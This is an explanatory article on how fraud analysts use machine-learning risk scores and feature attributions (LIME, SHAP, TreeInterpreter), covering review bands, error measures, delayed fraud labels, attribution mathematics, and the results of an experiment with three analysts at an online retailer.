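# Fraud analysts working with machine-learning scores and explanations: accuracy, decision time and trust

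## How a payment reaches a fraud analyst, and how the decision is measured

A fraud analyst reviews payments or accounts that a computer system has flagged as suspicious and decides whether to let them through. Banks, card companies and online shops employ analysts alongside machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past payments and give each new one a numerical score for how likely it is to be fraudulent. The model approves or blocks most payments without an analyst. The analyst reviews the doubtful ones, often with the score shown. Some systems also explain the score, usually by listing the details that raised or lowered it.

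Researchers have studied whether the score and the explanation help analysts in terms of accuracy, decision time and trust. An analyst who sees a score might catch more fraud, might only work faster, or might rely on the score precisely when it is wrong. The evidence is narrow, because the two experiments that used only working fraud analysts used the same three people at the same online retailer, and most of the research comes from Feedzai, a vendor of fraud-detection software, working with universities. Results from that retailer may not apply to a bank, where the work is partly different.

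### One payment at an online retailer

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran the first of the two experiments, in *How can I choose an explainer?*. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran the second, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, and described the retailer's system in more detail, without naming the company. Its model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees into one score, here from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved payments that scored under 500 (82.1% of the total) and declined those above 617 (3.2%). Payments between the two cut-offs, a range called the review band, went to an analyst.

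The retailer also had fixed rules that sent some payments to an analyst even though their scores lay outside the band. These made up 6.2% of the 231,362 payments in the data, all from the autumn of 2019. Amarasinghe and colleagues do not give the total share that people reviewed, but their figures imply that it was 14.7% if the percentages for automatic approval and decline already exclude the rule-flagged payments, and 20.9% if they do not. Neither share is unusual for online retail, where practice evidently varies a good deal. In a survey of 1,278 merchant professionals for the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), respondents said they screen an average of 21% of orders by hand and decline 18% of those. The council is a trade association, and its own members, mostly large firms, reported screening only 8% by hand.

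Suppose a payment for a pair of headphones scores 560. The analyst opens it in a web page that shows the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the basket, the type of browser and device, and the apparent location of the buyer's internet connection. Below that is the history of the card or customer account. The analyst mostly checks whether these details are consistent. A new shipping address is unremarkable if the customer has ordered from the same laptop for years, but more suspicious if the account is two hours old and the connection comes from another continent.

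The analyst then has three choices:

- **Approve.** If the buyer is genuine, the retailer has its sale. If not, the real cardholder disputes the charge and gets the money back, while the retailer has lost the goods and owes a surcharge to the card processor. A shop that lets through too much fraud also risks penalties from the processors, and may attract more fraudsters.
- **Decline.** This stops a fraud, or else turns away a legitimate customer, who may pay with another card or may not come back.
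- **Escalate.** A senior analyst takes over, does further research and perhaps contacts the customer. The answer is much more likely to be right but costs far more time. Amarasinghe and colleagues put the extra time at ten minutes per case after talking to the analysts.

The score of 560 does not mean a 56% chance of fraud, since only about 15% of the payments under review at this retailer were fraudulent. The model has already handled the payments it could separate clearly, so the analyst mostly sees scores within a 117-point range. Scores are probably less informative within that range than across the whole scale, which is one reason to doubt in advance that showing them will improve accuracy much.

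### What is different at a bank

A merchant can hold an order before shipping it, but a bank that issues cards has less time because a shopper at a till expects an answer at once. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a typical arrangement of five layers. The payment terminal first checks such things as the PIN and the balance. Blocking rules then refuse the most blatant cases within milliseconds, and the bank authorises whatever passes. After authorisation, hand-written scoring rules and a machine-learning model rate the payment. Finally, analysts work through the alerts, which are payments or accounts that a model or rule has sent for human review.

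The bank's analyst often reviews a payment after it has gone through and must decide whether to block the card before the next one. In the real card system studied in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), more than 90% of defrauded accounts had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud. The analyst settles a case by phoning the cardholder, which takes time, so a team can check only a few alerts a day. The Fraud Detection Handbook warns that analysts may ignore further alerts once too many have turned out false.

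Banks also handle kinds of fraud that a merchant's analyst seldom has to judge. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) collects the following figures for 2025 from the trade body's member firms.

| Type of fraud | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase with stolen card details | 3,196,962 | £423.5m |
| Takeover of someone's existing card account | 82,030 | £37.8m |
| New card account opened in someone else's name | 21,141 | £16.1m |
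| Transfer by an intruder through online, mobile or telephone banking | 37,646 | £104.4m |
| Scams in which the customer authorises the payment | 248,070 | £576.4m |

Both the retailer and the bank have to deal with the fraud in the first row. In an account takeover, the analyst sees the real customer's history, but someone else is now using the account. In new-account fraud, the analyst has no payment history, only an application and its documents.

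Authorised scams are even harder, because the real customer is making the payment, probably from their usual phone, and believes it is legitimate. UK Finance notes that victims of investment scams are likely to continue despite warnings, and that these scams often begin with small payments that look ordinary. The average romance scam involved 9.7 payments. An analyst who stops the second payment has to contradict a customer who insists that everything is fine, a situation that has no equivalent in the retailer's work and that neither of the two experiments with professionals tested.

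Liability differs too. When someone buys goods online with stolen card details, the merchant's bank typically takes the disputed money back from the merchant, a reversal known as a chargeback. The merchant can contest it, for instance by showing that the buyer passed an identity check at the time of payment, according to Visa's *Other Fraud*. With authorised scams, whether the customer or the bank bears the loss depends on the country. The Payment Systems Regulator, which published *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), has required reimbursement for many British victims since 7 October 2024. Its rules cover payments between UK accounts, up to £85,000, if the victim claims within 13 months. Across all authorised scams, including those outside the rules, British victims got back £354.3 million of the £576.4 million lost in 2025. In the European Economic Area in 2024, by contrast, customers bore about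 85% of the losses on fraudulent credit transfers, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). A bank that approves a scam can therefore lose much more money directly in one country than in another.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

How well an analyst appears to perform depends heavily on the measure used and on the base rate, which is the share of reviewed cases that are fraudulent. Fraud can be far more common in a review queue than among all payments. The European Banking Authority puts fraud at around 0.002% of the value of all payments in its area, whereas the retailer's analysts worked with a base rate of 15%.

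The table below uses invented numbers with the same base rate. An analyst reviewed 100 payments, 15 of them fraudulent, and approved or declined each one without escalating any.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Approved | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Four measures follow from it.

- **Recall** is the share of fraudulent cases that the analyst catches: 9 of 15, or 60%.
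- **False positive rate** is the share of legitimate cases that the analyst wrongly declines: 11 of 85, or about 13%.
- **Precision** is the share of declined cases that really were fraudulent: 9 of 20, or 45%.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that were right: 9 plus 74 out of 100, or 83%.

Suppose a colleague approves all 100 payments without looking. The colleague is right about the 85 legitimate ones, so their accuracy is 85%, two points higher than that of the analyst who stopped nine frauds. Their recall is zero, and their precision is undefined because they declined no payments. Accuracy becomes more misleading as fraud gets rarer. The Fraud Detection Handbook gives an example in which 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, so approving everything is right 99.9% of the time. It also reports that the field has no agreed replacement for accuracy.

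Unlike precision and accuracy, recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the base rate as long as the analyst's behaviour stays the same. If the analyst in the table, with 60% recall and a 13% false positive rate, reviewed a set of payments of which half were fraudulent, precision would rise from 45% to 82% and accuracy would fall from 83% to about 74%, although the analyst would be no better or worse at the job. Accuracy figures from studies with different base rates therefore cannot be compared directly. In practice, the analyst's behaviour may also change with the base rate, because people who expect little fraud may decline fewer payments.

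Jesus and colleagues preferred accuracy, recall and the false positive rate to precision because the experimenter fixes the number of fraudulent and legitimate cases in advance, and can work out how many are needed for a reliable result. The denominator of precision is the number of declines, which isn't known until the analysts have finished.

All four measures treat a $20 payment and a $2,000 one alike. Accuracy also treats missing a fraud and declining a legitimate payment as equally bad, which a merchant would not. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used Percent Dollar Regret, a measure of lost revenue that weights each mistake by the value of the payment and the type of error. They counted escalated cases as correct, assuming the senior analyst gets the answer right, and added the ten minutes to decision time.

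### Where the true labels come from

The table depends on knowing which 15 payments were fraudulent, but in live work nobody knows this on the day. Merchants find out mainly through chargebacks and banks through customer reports, and both can take a long time to arrive.

In the 2022 study of the real card system, only 1% of defrauded cards had been blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day; for most it took up to a week or ten days. A merchant may wait longer, because Visa's rules allow 120 calendar days to dispute a fraudulent remote purchase, according to ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*. A month without a dispute therefore does not prove that a payment was legitimate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) uses the term "blind period" for the time between a decision and its outcome, and puts the time from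 suspecting a problem to confirming it at six months or more in some cases. Victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened.

The labels that do arrive contain errors in both directions. Some cardholders rarely look at their statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out, and a fraud that nobody reports is labelled as a genuine payment. Other customers dispute charges for purchases they made themselves. Merchants in the Merchant Risk Council survey believed that such misuse accounted for 17% of their fraud disputes, but they are not neutral judges of this.

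For many declined payments, the merchant never learns whether they were fraudulent. No money has moved, so the cardholder has nothing to dispute. Thieves and wrongly refused customers both go elsewhere, and the merchant's records may look the same in either case. In the table, the merchant eventually learns that 6 of the approved payments were fraudulent and 74 were legitimate, but sees only the total for the declined row. If *x* of the 20 declined payments were fraudulent, recall is *x* / (*x* + 6), which could be anywhere from 0%, if all 20 were legitimate, to 77%, if all 20 were fraudulent. The false positive rate could be anywhere from 21% to 0%. A merchant that relies on chargebacks alone therefore cannot tell a very good analyst from a very bad one if both decline equally often and let the same amount of fraud through.

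Contacting the customer closes part of this gap. A senior analyst at the retailer could do this for an escalated case, and bank analysts do it routinely and record the customer's answer in the system as a label. But bank analysts can only contact customers about the alerts they have time to check, and those alerts come from the model, so the labels provide little information about payments the model did not flag.

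Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes random audits as a remedy. Analysts would determine whether each payment in a random sample was fraudulent, including payments that the system would otherwise have approved or blocked by itself. Random selection avoids the gaps in the data left by earlier decisions, but the audits take analysts' time immediately, while the labels arrive later. Deng also proves that, without an assumption about how fast fraud changes, everything observed so far is compatible with an error rate of either 0% or 100% for payments whose labels are still outstanding. Deng tested the scheme on existing datasets with simulated audits, so its cost in a working fraud department remains unknown.

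Experimenters can avoid the wait by giving analysts old payments, as both teams did with the retailer's data from 2019. However, the outcomes of payments that the retailer declined are still unknown, and Amarasinghe and colleagues do not explain where their fraud labels came from. If some payments were labeled fraudulent only because an earlier analyst declined them, then recall in the experiment partly measures agreement with that analyst. This would affect every condition of the experiment to a similar degree, so it would distort the absolute figures more than the comparisons between conditions.

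### Trust, reliance, confidence and automation bias

Besides accuracy and speed, which describe analysts' performance, four terms describe how analysts relate to the model. People often use these four terms interchangeably, which causes problems.

**Trust** is an analyst's stated belief that the model or its explanation is dependable. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire or an interview.

**Reliance** is how closely the analyst's decisions follow the model. It can differ from the trust an analyst expresses, since someone who reports great trust may decide exactly as before, and someone who complains about the model may follow it every time. Reliance is hard to measure inside a review band, because a score of 560 doesn't correspond to either approval or decline. About the best one can do is check whether declines become more common as the score rises, and whether that increase is steeper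 when the analyst can see the score than when it is hidden.

**Confidence** is how sure the analyst says they are of their decision in a particular case. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked for a rating after each decision, and also counted escalations as a sign of doubt that does not rely on self-report. The analyst's confidence is separate from the model's. Jesus and colleagues observe that users may read a score near either end of the scale as a confident prediction and one near the middle as an uncertain one.

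**Automation bias** means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose the headphones had scored 610, close to automatic decline, but were going to an address where the same customer had received twenty undisputed orders. An analyst who declined the payment because of the score would show automation bias. Relying heavily on the score does not by itself prove the bias, because it is sensible to follow a model that is usually right. To demonstrate the bias, an experiment needs payments that the model misjudged, on-screen evidence that would reveal the mistake, and a true label to check the decision against.

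## How a score is explained, and why that might or might not help

An analyst who sees only that a payment scored 560 cannot tell which details produced the number. The usual remedy is a feature attribution, which lists how much each of the model's input features raised or lowered the score. Both experiments with working analysts included LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, three methods of computing such lists. All three work on a finished model, so a retailer can add them without retraining it. They can give different lists for the same payment.

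### Three ways of dividing up a score

Take the headphones payment again, and suppose that the retailer's model is a single decision tree that uses only two facts:

- If the account is more than a day old, the score is 160.
- If the account is newer and the shipping and billing addresses match, the score is also 160.
- If the account is newer and the addresses differ, the score is 560.

The buyer's account is two hours old and the addresses differ, hence 560. Suppose also that the four combinations of account age and address were equally common among past payments, so that the average score was 260. (All these numbers are invented.)

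LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the model's outputs and ignores how it works inside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the payment, each with some of the features changed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the real payment.
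4. Fit a simple linear formula to the weighted scores, using only a handful of features. Its coefficients are the attribution.

LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimizes L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). Here *f* is the fraud model, π is the set of weights, L is the weighted squared difference between the scores from *f* and *g*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, in practice a cap on the number of features.

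With two yes-or-no facts there are four possible copies, scoring 560, 160, 160 and 160. If each changed fact halves a copy's weight, the best-fitting formula gives 267 points each to the new account and the address. It estimates the payment's score as 516 instead of the actual 560, because no straight-line formula fits all four scores exactly. With equal weights, the new account and the address would get 200 points each. The size of a LIME contribution therefore depends partly on how someone chose to weight the copies.

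A LIME explanation also depends on chance. A real payment has too many possible copies to try them all, so LIME draws a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in the result. To deal with this, Jesus and colleagues fixed the random seed and used 5,000 copies per payment. A fixed seed makes the explanation repeatable, but a different seed might still have produced a different list.

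TreeInterpreter, by contrast, works only on decision trees and forests of them. Each branching point in a tree has an average score, calculated from the past payments that reached it. TreeInterpreter follows the payment down the tree and credits each change in that average to the feature just tested. The headphones payment starts at 260. Among payments from new accounts, the average is 360, so the new account gets +100. Among those whose addresses also differ, the average is 560, which becomes the payment's score, so the address gets +200. The package's description on PyPI, the public index of Python software, defines the prediction as a bias (here 260) plus one contribution per feature. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska, Palczewski and colleagues, 2013) describes the method for a forest, which repeats the calculation in every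 tree and averages the results.

SHAP, from SHapley Additive exPlanations, applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between this payment's score and the average. The contribution of feature *i* is

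φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where

- φᵢ is the number of points credited to feature *i*;
- M is the number of features;
- S is a set of features that does not include *i*, and the sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one;
- |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1);
- v(S) is the score one would expect knowing only the features in S;
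- v(S ∪ {i}) is the expected score once feature *i* is known as well.

The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of learning the features in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. The second is the difference that learning feature *i* makes once the features in S are known. A SHAP value is therefore the average difference that learning a feature makes over all possible orders.

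The headphones payment has two facts, which can be considered in two orders. If the account's age comes first, it raises the expected score from 260 to 360, and the address then raises it to 560. In the other order, the address raises it from 260 to 360 and the account's age from 360 to 560. Each fact adds 100 points when it comes first and 200 when it comes second, so SHAP assigns each the average, 150.

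TreeInterpreter assigned 100 to the account and 200 to the address because it considers the two facts only in the order in which the tree tests them. But they play the same part in this model, since the score is high only if both are present. The tree could just as well have tested the address first, and TreeInterpreter would then have given the larger number to the account.

### Does the disagreement matter?

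It can make TreeInterpreter's numbers change in the wrong direction. Suppose the retailer retrains its model, and a mismatched address now adds 40 points whether or not the account is new. The headphones payment scores 600, and the average is 280. The address now separates high scores from low ones better than account age does, so the new tree tests it first.

| | New account, first tree | Address, first tree | New account, second tree | Address, second tree |
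|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | +100 | +200 | +200 | +120 |
| SHAP | +150 | +150 | +150 | +170 |

The address has more influence in the second tree than in the first. SHAP's figure for it rises from 150 to 170, but TreeInterpreter's falls from 200 to 120, below its figure for the new account. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) demonstrated the problem in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with a similar medical example, using fever and cough as the two facts. They also showed their first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the change in risk between the two facts. Most often, people split it equally, as SHAP does. The least common answer was to give more of it to the fact the tree tested second, as TreeInterpreter does.

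In a real forest, different trees test features in different orders, and averaging over them should bring the two methods closer together without making them identical. On real payments, Jesus and colleagues found that the three methods listed only partly overlapping features.

SHAP has the better mathematical credentials. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties at once:

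- The contributions add up to the score (local accuracy).
- A missing feature gets nothing (missingness).
- If a model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before, the feature's contribution does not fall (consistency).

TreeInterpreter fails the third property. LIME can fail the first property, as the 516 above illustrates, or the third. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if its usual weights are replaced with specific weights derived from the formula.

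The amount of computation needed to calculate SHAP values exactly was once a serious objection to using them. The retailer's model had 111 features, and the number of possible subsets of those features has 34 digits. Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, a faster method for tree-based models, which both experiments with analysts used. It could explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

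But the proof starts from a given v(S), and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of v(S) also affects the result. When features are correlated, it is hard to decide what "not knowing" one of them should mean. Suppose a model uses only account age, and scores new accounts 560 and old ones 160. Half of all accounts are new, and 80% of new accounts have mismatched addresses, against 20% of old ones. For a payment from a new account with a mismatched address, one version of SHAP fills in the unknown account age from all payments, and gives account age +200 and the address 0. Another version fills it in from payments with the same kind of address. Because a mismatched address makes a new account likelier, this version gives the address +60 and account age +140. An analyst would then see the address listed as a reason for the score, although the model never used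 it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such formulations.

All three methods also handle combinations of facts poorly. Suppose the analyst reviewing the headphones payment learns that the shipping address belongs to the buyer's parents and is harmless. Going by the SHAP list, the analyst would subtract the address's 150 points and get 410. But the first tree would give 160 if the addresses matched, because the new account counts only when the addresses differ. Lundberg and colleagues proposed separate values for pairs of features to address this, but 111 features make 6,105 pairs, too many to read during a review.

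### What the analyst sees

In both experiments at the retailer, the screen showed analysts only the six features that raised or lowered the score the most, with the largest contribution first. Jesus and colleagues translated the features' technical names into plain language and their values into familiar units, such as days instead of seconds. Features that raised the score appeared in red and those that lowered it in green. The format was the same for all three methods so that analysts would react to the content and not the design.

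For the headphones order, the list might show "account opened 2 hours ago" and "shipping address differs from billing address" in red, and "email address in use for 6 years" in green. It leaves out the 105 features below the top six, which together may account for a good part of the score. If a fact is missing from the list, the analyst cannot tell whether it had a small effect or none.

Some systems reduce the list to a reason code, a short phrase such as "new account, unmatched address". Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested a screen that showed a score, its percentile, a bar chart of the contributions, and reason codes derived from those contributions.

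de Lima and Pisani (2026), who compared SHAP and LIME on three sets of card payments in *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques*, doubt that showing the raw numbers is enough for people who have to make decisions. They point to an alternative, known as evaluative AI, in which the system lays out evidence for each possible decision and does not argue for its own output. The red and green list goes some way towards that. But it contains only the evidence that moved the model, and a fact that ought to have counted in the buyer's favour does not appear if the model gave it no weight.

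### The case for showing explanations

A list of six features might draw attention to something an analyst would have missed in the minute or so spent on a payment, since the model processes every feature every time. The model may also use quantities that are hard to work out by eye, such as how this purchase compares with the customer's usual pattern. Amarasinghe and colleagues expected explanations to help in this way, and to help analysts confirm or override the score.

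Explanations might also show that a model relies on the wrong cues. There is experimental evidence for this, though from outside fraud detection. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world. After LIME highlighted the parts of each picture that drove the prediction, three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

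In another of their experiments, people without such training compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The first scored 94.0% on the original test data and the second 88.6%, but on new web pages the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. The first had learned accidental cues, such as the word "Posting" in message headers. Most participants picked the better classifier after reading explanations, whereas the original test scores would have led them to the worse one.

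A fraud model could have similar faults. It might have learned to penalise a brand of phone because one gang used it, and an analyst who repeatedly saw the phone at the top of the list could report this. The report would help whoever maintains the model. But the participants judged a whole model from several examples and could reject it, whereas a fraud analyst has to decide about one payment while the model stays in use. The explanation helps with that decision only if the analyst notices that the score rests on a poor reason, and many wrong scores rest on good reasons.

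The third expected benefit is speed. Jesus and colleagues argue that an explanation can point the analyst to the information that most influenced the model's score, which should shorten the search. But the explanation's six extra lines save time only if the analyst reads less of the rest of the page. An analyst who still reads the whole page and then checks the six lines against it will take longer.

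### The case against

The score and the explanation come largely from data that the analyst already has. The model calculates the score from the payment's features, and the explanation depends on those same features and the model. Neither adds a fact about the buyer unless the model uses data that the page leaves out. An ideal analyst, who read everything and knew how strongly each detail indicates fraud, would learn nothing from either. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the retailer's model may pick up much the same signals as its analysts.

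Real analysts hurry, and none has seen as many payments as the model trained on. The score may help them judge how much a detail should count, even if they have already noticed it. This is a good reason to show the score but a weaker reason to add an explanation, because the score already reflects the weight the model gave each detail.

The review band also weakens the case for the score, because the clearest payments never reach the analyst. Suppose the fraud rate rises steadily from 10% among payments that score 500 to 20% among those that score 617, which would fit the average of about 15%. Suppose also that missing a fraud costs four times as much as declining a legitimate payment. Declining a payment then saves money on average only if the chance of fraud exceeds 20%. No score in the band indicates a higher chance than that, so an analyst who knew only the score should approve every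 payment, whether it scored 510 or 610. The difference between those scores could still change a decision when combined with other evidence, but even at 610 about four in five payments would be legitimate. The retailer's actual fraud rate may rise faster than this, which would make the score more useful.

Explanations may also be less informative in the band. Palczewska and colleagues work through a forest of two trees that classifies irises. For one plant the trees disagree, and the forest's prediction is exactly 50%. Petal length decided the outcome in each tree, but in opposite directions, so the explanation gives it an average contribution of zero, the same as every other feature. Contributions would rarely cancel exactly in a large forest, but a middling score can still come from trees that disagree, and averaging their contributions hides the disagreement.

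The most serious objection is that an attribution describes why the score is high, not whether the payment is fraudulent. For example, a thief and someone buying a birthday present might each open an account and, the same afternoon, send headphones to an address other than their own. If all 111 features match, the two payments get the same score and, with the same settings, the same explanation. No attribution method can tell them apart, however faithfully it describes the model, because the model does not distinguish between them.

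Payments that merely resemble each other raise a similar problem. SHAP and TreeInterpreter measure contributions relative to an average score, and most of the retailer's payments scored below 500. If the average is well below the band, the contributions for every payment in the band must add up to a positive number, whether or not the payment is fraudulent. Most lists will then lean towards red. They explain why the payment looks riskier than an average one, but the analyst needs to know whether it is riskier than the others in the queue.

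*Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, a manuscript submitted to *PeerJ Computer Science*, measures how similar the explanations for real frauds and false alarms can be. It compares four types of model on a public dataset of 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. Each model raised an alert on no more than about 1% of legitimate payments, but because fraud was so rare, more than four in five alerts were false. For each alert, the study calculated how much of the total SHAP contribution, ignoring plus and minus signs, came from the three features that contributed most. The average was about 54% for real frauds and 55% for false alarms. The manuscript concludes that attributions for false alarms can closely resemble those for true fraud, and that analysts should not rely on them alone to sort alerts.

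That conclusion is plausible, but the measurement supports only part of it. It shows that explanations of true and false alarms are about equally concentrated on a few features, but not that they involve the same ones. Two explanations could each have 54% of their weight in their top three features and have no feature in common. A stronger test would check whether people who saw only the explanations could tell frauds from false alarms better than people who saw only the scores. This dataset would suit such a test with analysts poorly because, as de Lima and Pisani note, 28 of its 30 features are outputs of a statistical transformation, with labels such as V1 and V2 that mean nothing to a reader.

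Explanations may also make wrong scores more convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues describe an image classifier that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, and they remark that such an explanation increases trust because it shows the classifier was not behaving unreasonably. That is a fair reaction to the classifier as a whole, but it could be harmful in fraud review, because a false alarm with two sensible reasons in red looks just like a correct one.

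### When an analyst and a model can do better together

An analyst and a model together can still do better than either one alone if they make mistakes on different payments and the analyst can tell which of them is wrong when they disagree.

Suppose the analyst from the previous section, who was right about 83 of 100 payments, works with a model that is right about 80 when one converts its scores into approvals and declines. Their results might overlap like this:

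| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 70 | 13 |
| Analyst wrong | 10 | 7 |

The analyst and the model disagree about 23 payments. An analyst who resolved every disagreement correctly would get 93 payments right. One who tossed a coin for each would average 81.5, which is worse than the 83 the analyst would get by ignoring the model. To beat 83, the analyst has to resolve more than 13 of the 23 disagreements correctly, or about 57%. In general, if only the analyst is right in *a* cases and only the model in *m* cases, then to beat the better of the two alone, the share of disagreements resolved correctly must exceed the larger of *a* and *m*, divided by *a* + *m*.

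Now suppose that the analyst and the model are both right about the same 80 payments, and the analyst is also right about 3 others. Their individual accuracies are still 83 and 80, but the model is never right when the analyst is wrong, so no explanation could raise the total above 83. This is a risk when both use the same data in the same way. Their mistakes differ more if the analyst has information that the model lacks, for instance that the shipping address is a student residence, where new accounts and unfamiliar addresses are normal.

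An explanation might help the analyst settle disagreements with the model correctly, though it has little effect on how far their mistakes overlap. If the list shows that the score rests mainly on the unfamiliar address, an analyst who recognises the residence has a reason to overrule it. An analyst without that knowledge can rely only on the list, which may look the same whether the model is right or wrong.

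In that case, an explanation could do harm simply by being persuasive. Suppose that in the first example it leads the analyst to accept the model's answer in 80% of disagreements, regardless of who is right. The pair would get 80.6 payments right on average, fewer than with the coin. The result would move closer to the model's own 80 as the analyst gave way more often.

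## The first experiment with working fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues tested the effect of explanations by asking three fraud analysts, all experienced users of the retailer's review system, to decide on old payments. Sometimes the analysts saw only the payment's details, sometimes the model score as well, and sometimes the score with an explanation.

Jesus and colleagues call their procedure the XAI Test, after the usual abbreviation for explainable AI. It has five steps:

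1. State the hypotheses, for instance that the score makes analysts more accurate.
2. Settle the set-up: the analysts, the model, the explanation methods, the payments and the measures of performance.
3. Choose the statistical tests and the sample sizes.
4. Run three stages, with data only, then data and score, then data, score and explanation.
5. Apply the tests to the results.

The middle stage is the useful part of this design because it separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the score it explains. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a medical trial that lacked such a stage. Five anaesthetists had to spot patients at risk of low blood oxygen, either unaided or with both a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation. They did better with the help, but the trial could not show whether the explanation contributed anything.

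### Setting up the stages

The experiment used 1,300 payments from November 2019, all from the review band and scored by the retailer's random forest. Jesus and colleagues drew the sample so that half the payments were fraudulent, instead of the usual 15%. The analysts could approve or decline each payment but not escalate it.

The first two stages had 200 cases each, a compromise because the analysts had limited time. Jesus and colleagues used the results to choose the size of the third stage, which had 300 cases for each of LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each analyst reviewed 100 cases per method. This sample size was meant to give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points, if one existed, so the experiment could easily miss a smaller effect.

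Jesus and colleagues counted a difference as statistically significant if its p-value was below 0.10. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. They chose 0.10 over the stricter 0.05 used in many fields because they considered a false discovery and a missed effect equally serious.

### Faster with the score, and apparently less accurate

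| What the analyst saw | Cases | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Average time | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
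| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

(Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between the analysts and is explained below.)

The clearest result was that analysts took 25% less time per payment in the score stage than in the data-only stage (p < 0.01). They were also significantly faster with each type of explanation than with data alone, but no explanation significantly changed decision time compared with the score alone. Among the three explanation methods, analysts decided faster with TreeInterpreter than with LIME (p < 0.01) or SHAP (p = 0.091).

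The paper appears to contain two minor errors. The text describes all three explanation methods as slower than the score alone, but the table lists TreeInterpreter as 1.6 seconds faster. The p-values for the comparisons with data only, 0.0001 for LIME and 0.09 for TreeInterpreter, also look swapped, since TreeInterpreter differed more from data only than LIME did. Neither error affects which results passed the threshold.

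Accuracy fell by 11 points when analysts saw the model's score as well as the data (p = 0.08), a drop that is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. No difference in recall or the false positive rate was significant. Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with each of the three explanations than with the score alone, but none of these gains was significant, and none brought accuracy back to the data-only level. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that explanations had significantly raised accuracy in the first experiment. Jesus and colleagues reported no such gain, but their sample was too small to rule one out, since they had planned it to detect differences of 15 points.

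### An uneven mix of frauds

The 11-point fall is also less solid than the p-value suggests, for a reason that neither team mentions. The two stages apparently had different base rates, which affects accuracy. If *f* is the base rate, then

accuracy = *f* × recall + (1 − *f*) × (1 − false positive rate)

Solving this for *f*, the share of frauds, with the published figures gives 46% in the data-only stage and 53% in the score stage. The figures are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 decisions in the data-only stage and 104 among 196 in the score stage. The three explanation conditions are very close to the intended 50%. One possible cause of the deviation in the other two stages is that some payments went to all three analysts and counted three times.

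The imbalance matters because the analysts approved most payments. Someone who approved everything would have been right 54% of the time in the data-only stage and 47% of the time in the score stage, so the second set of payments was harder for anyone inclined to approve. With an equal mix of frauds and legitimate payments, and the same recall and false positive rates, the accuracies would have been:

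| What the analyst saw | Accuracy as published | Accuracy with an equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 52.7% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 58.5% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 56.4% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 59.5% |

The fall shrinks from 11 points to a little over 7, and SHAP ends up within a point of data only.

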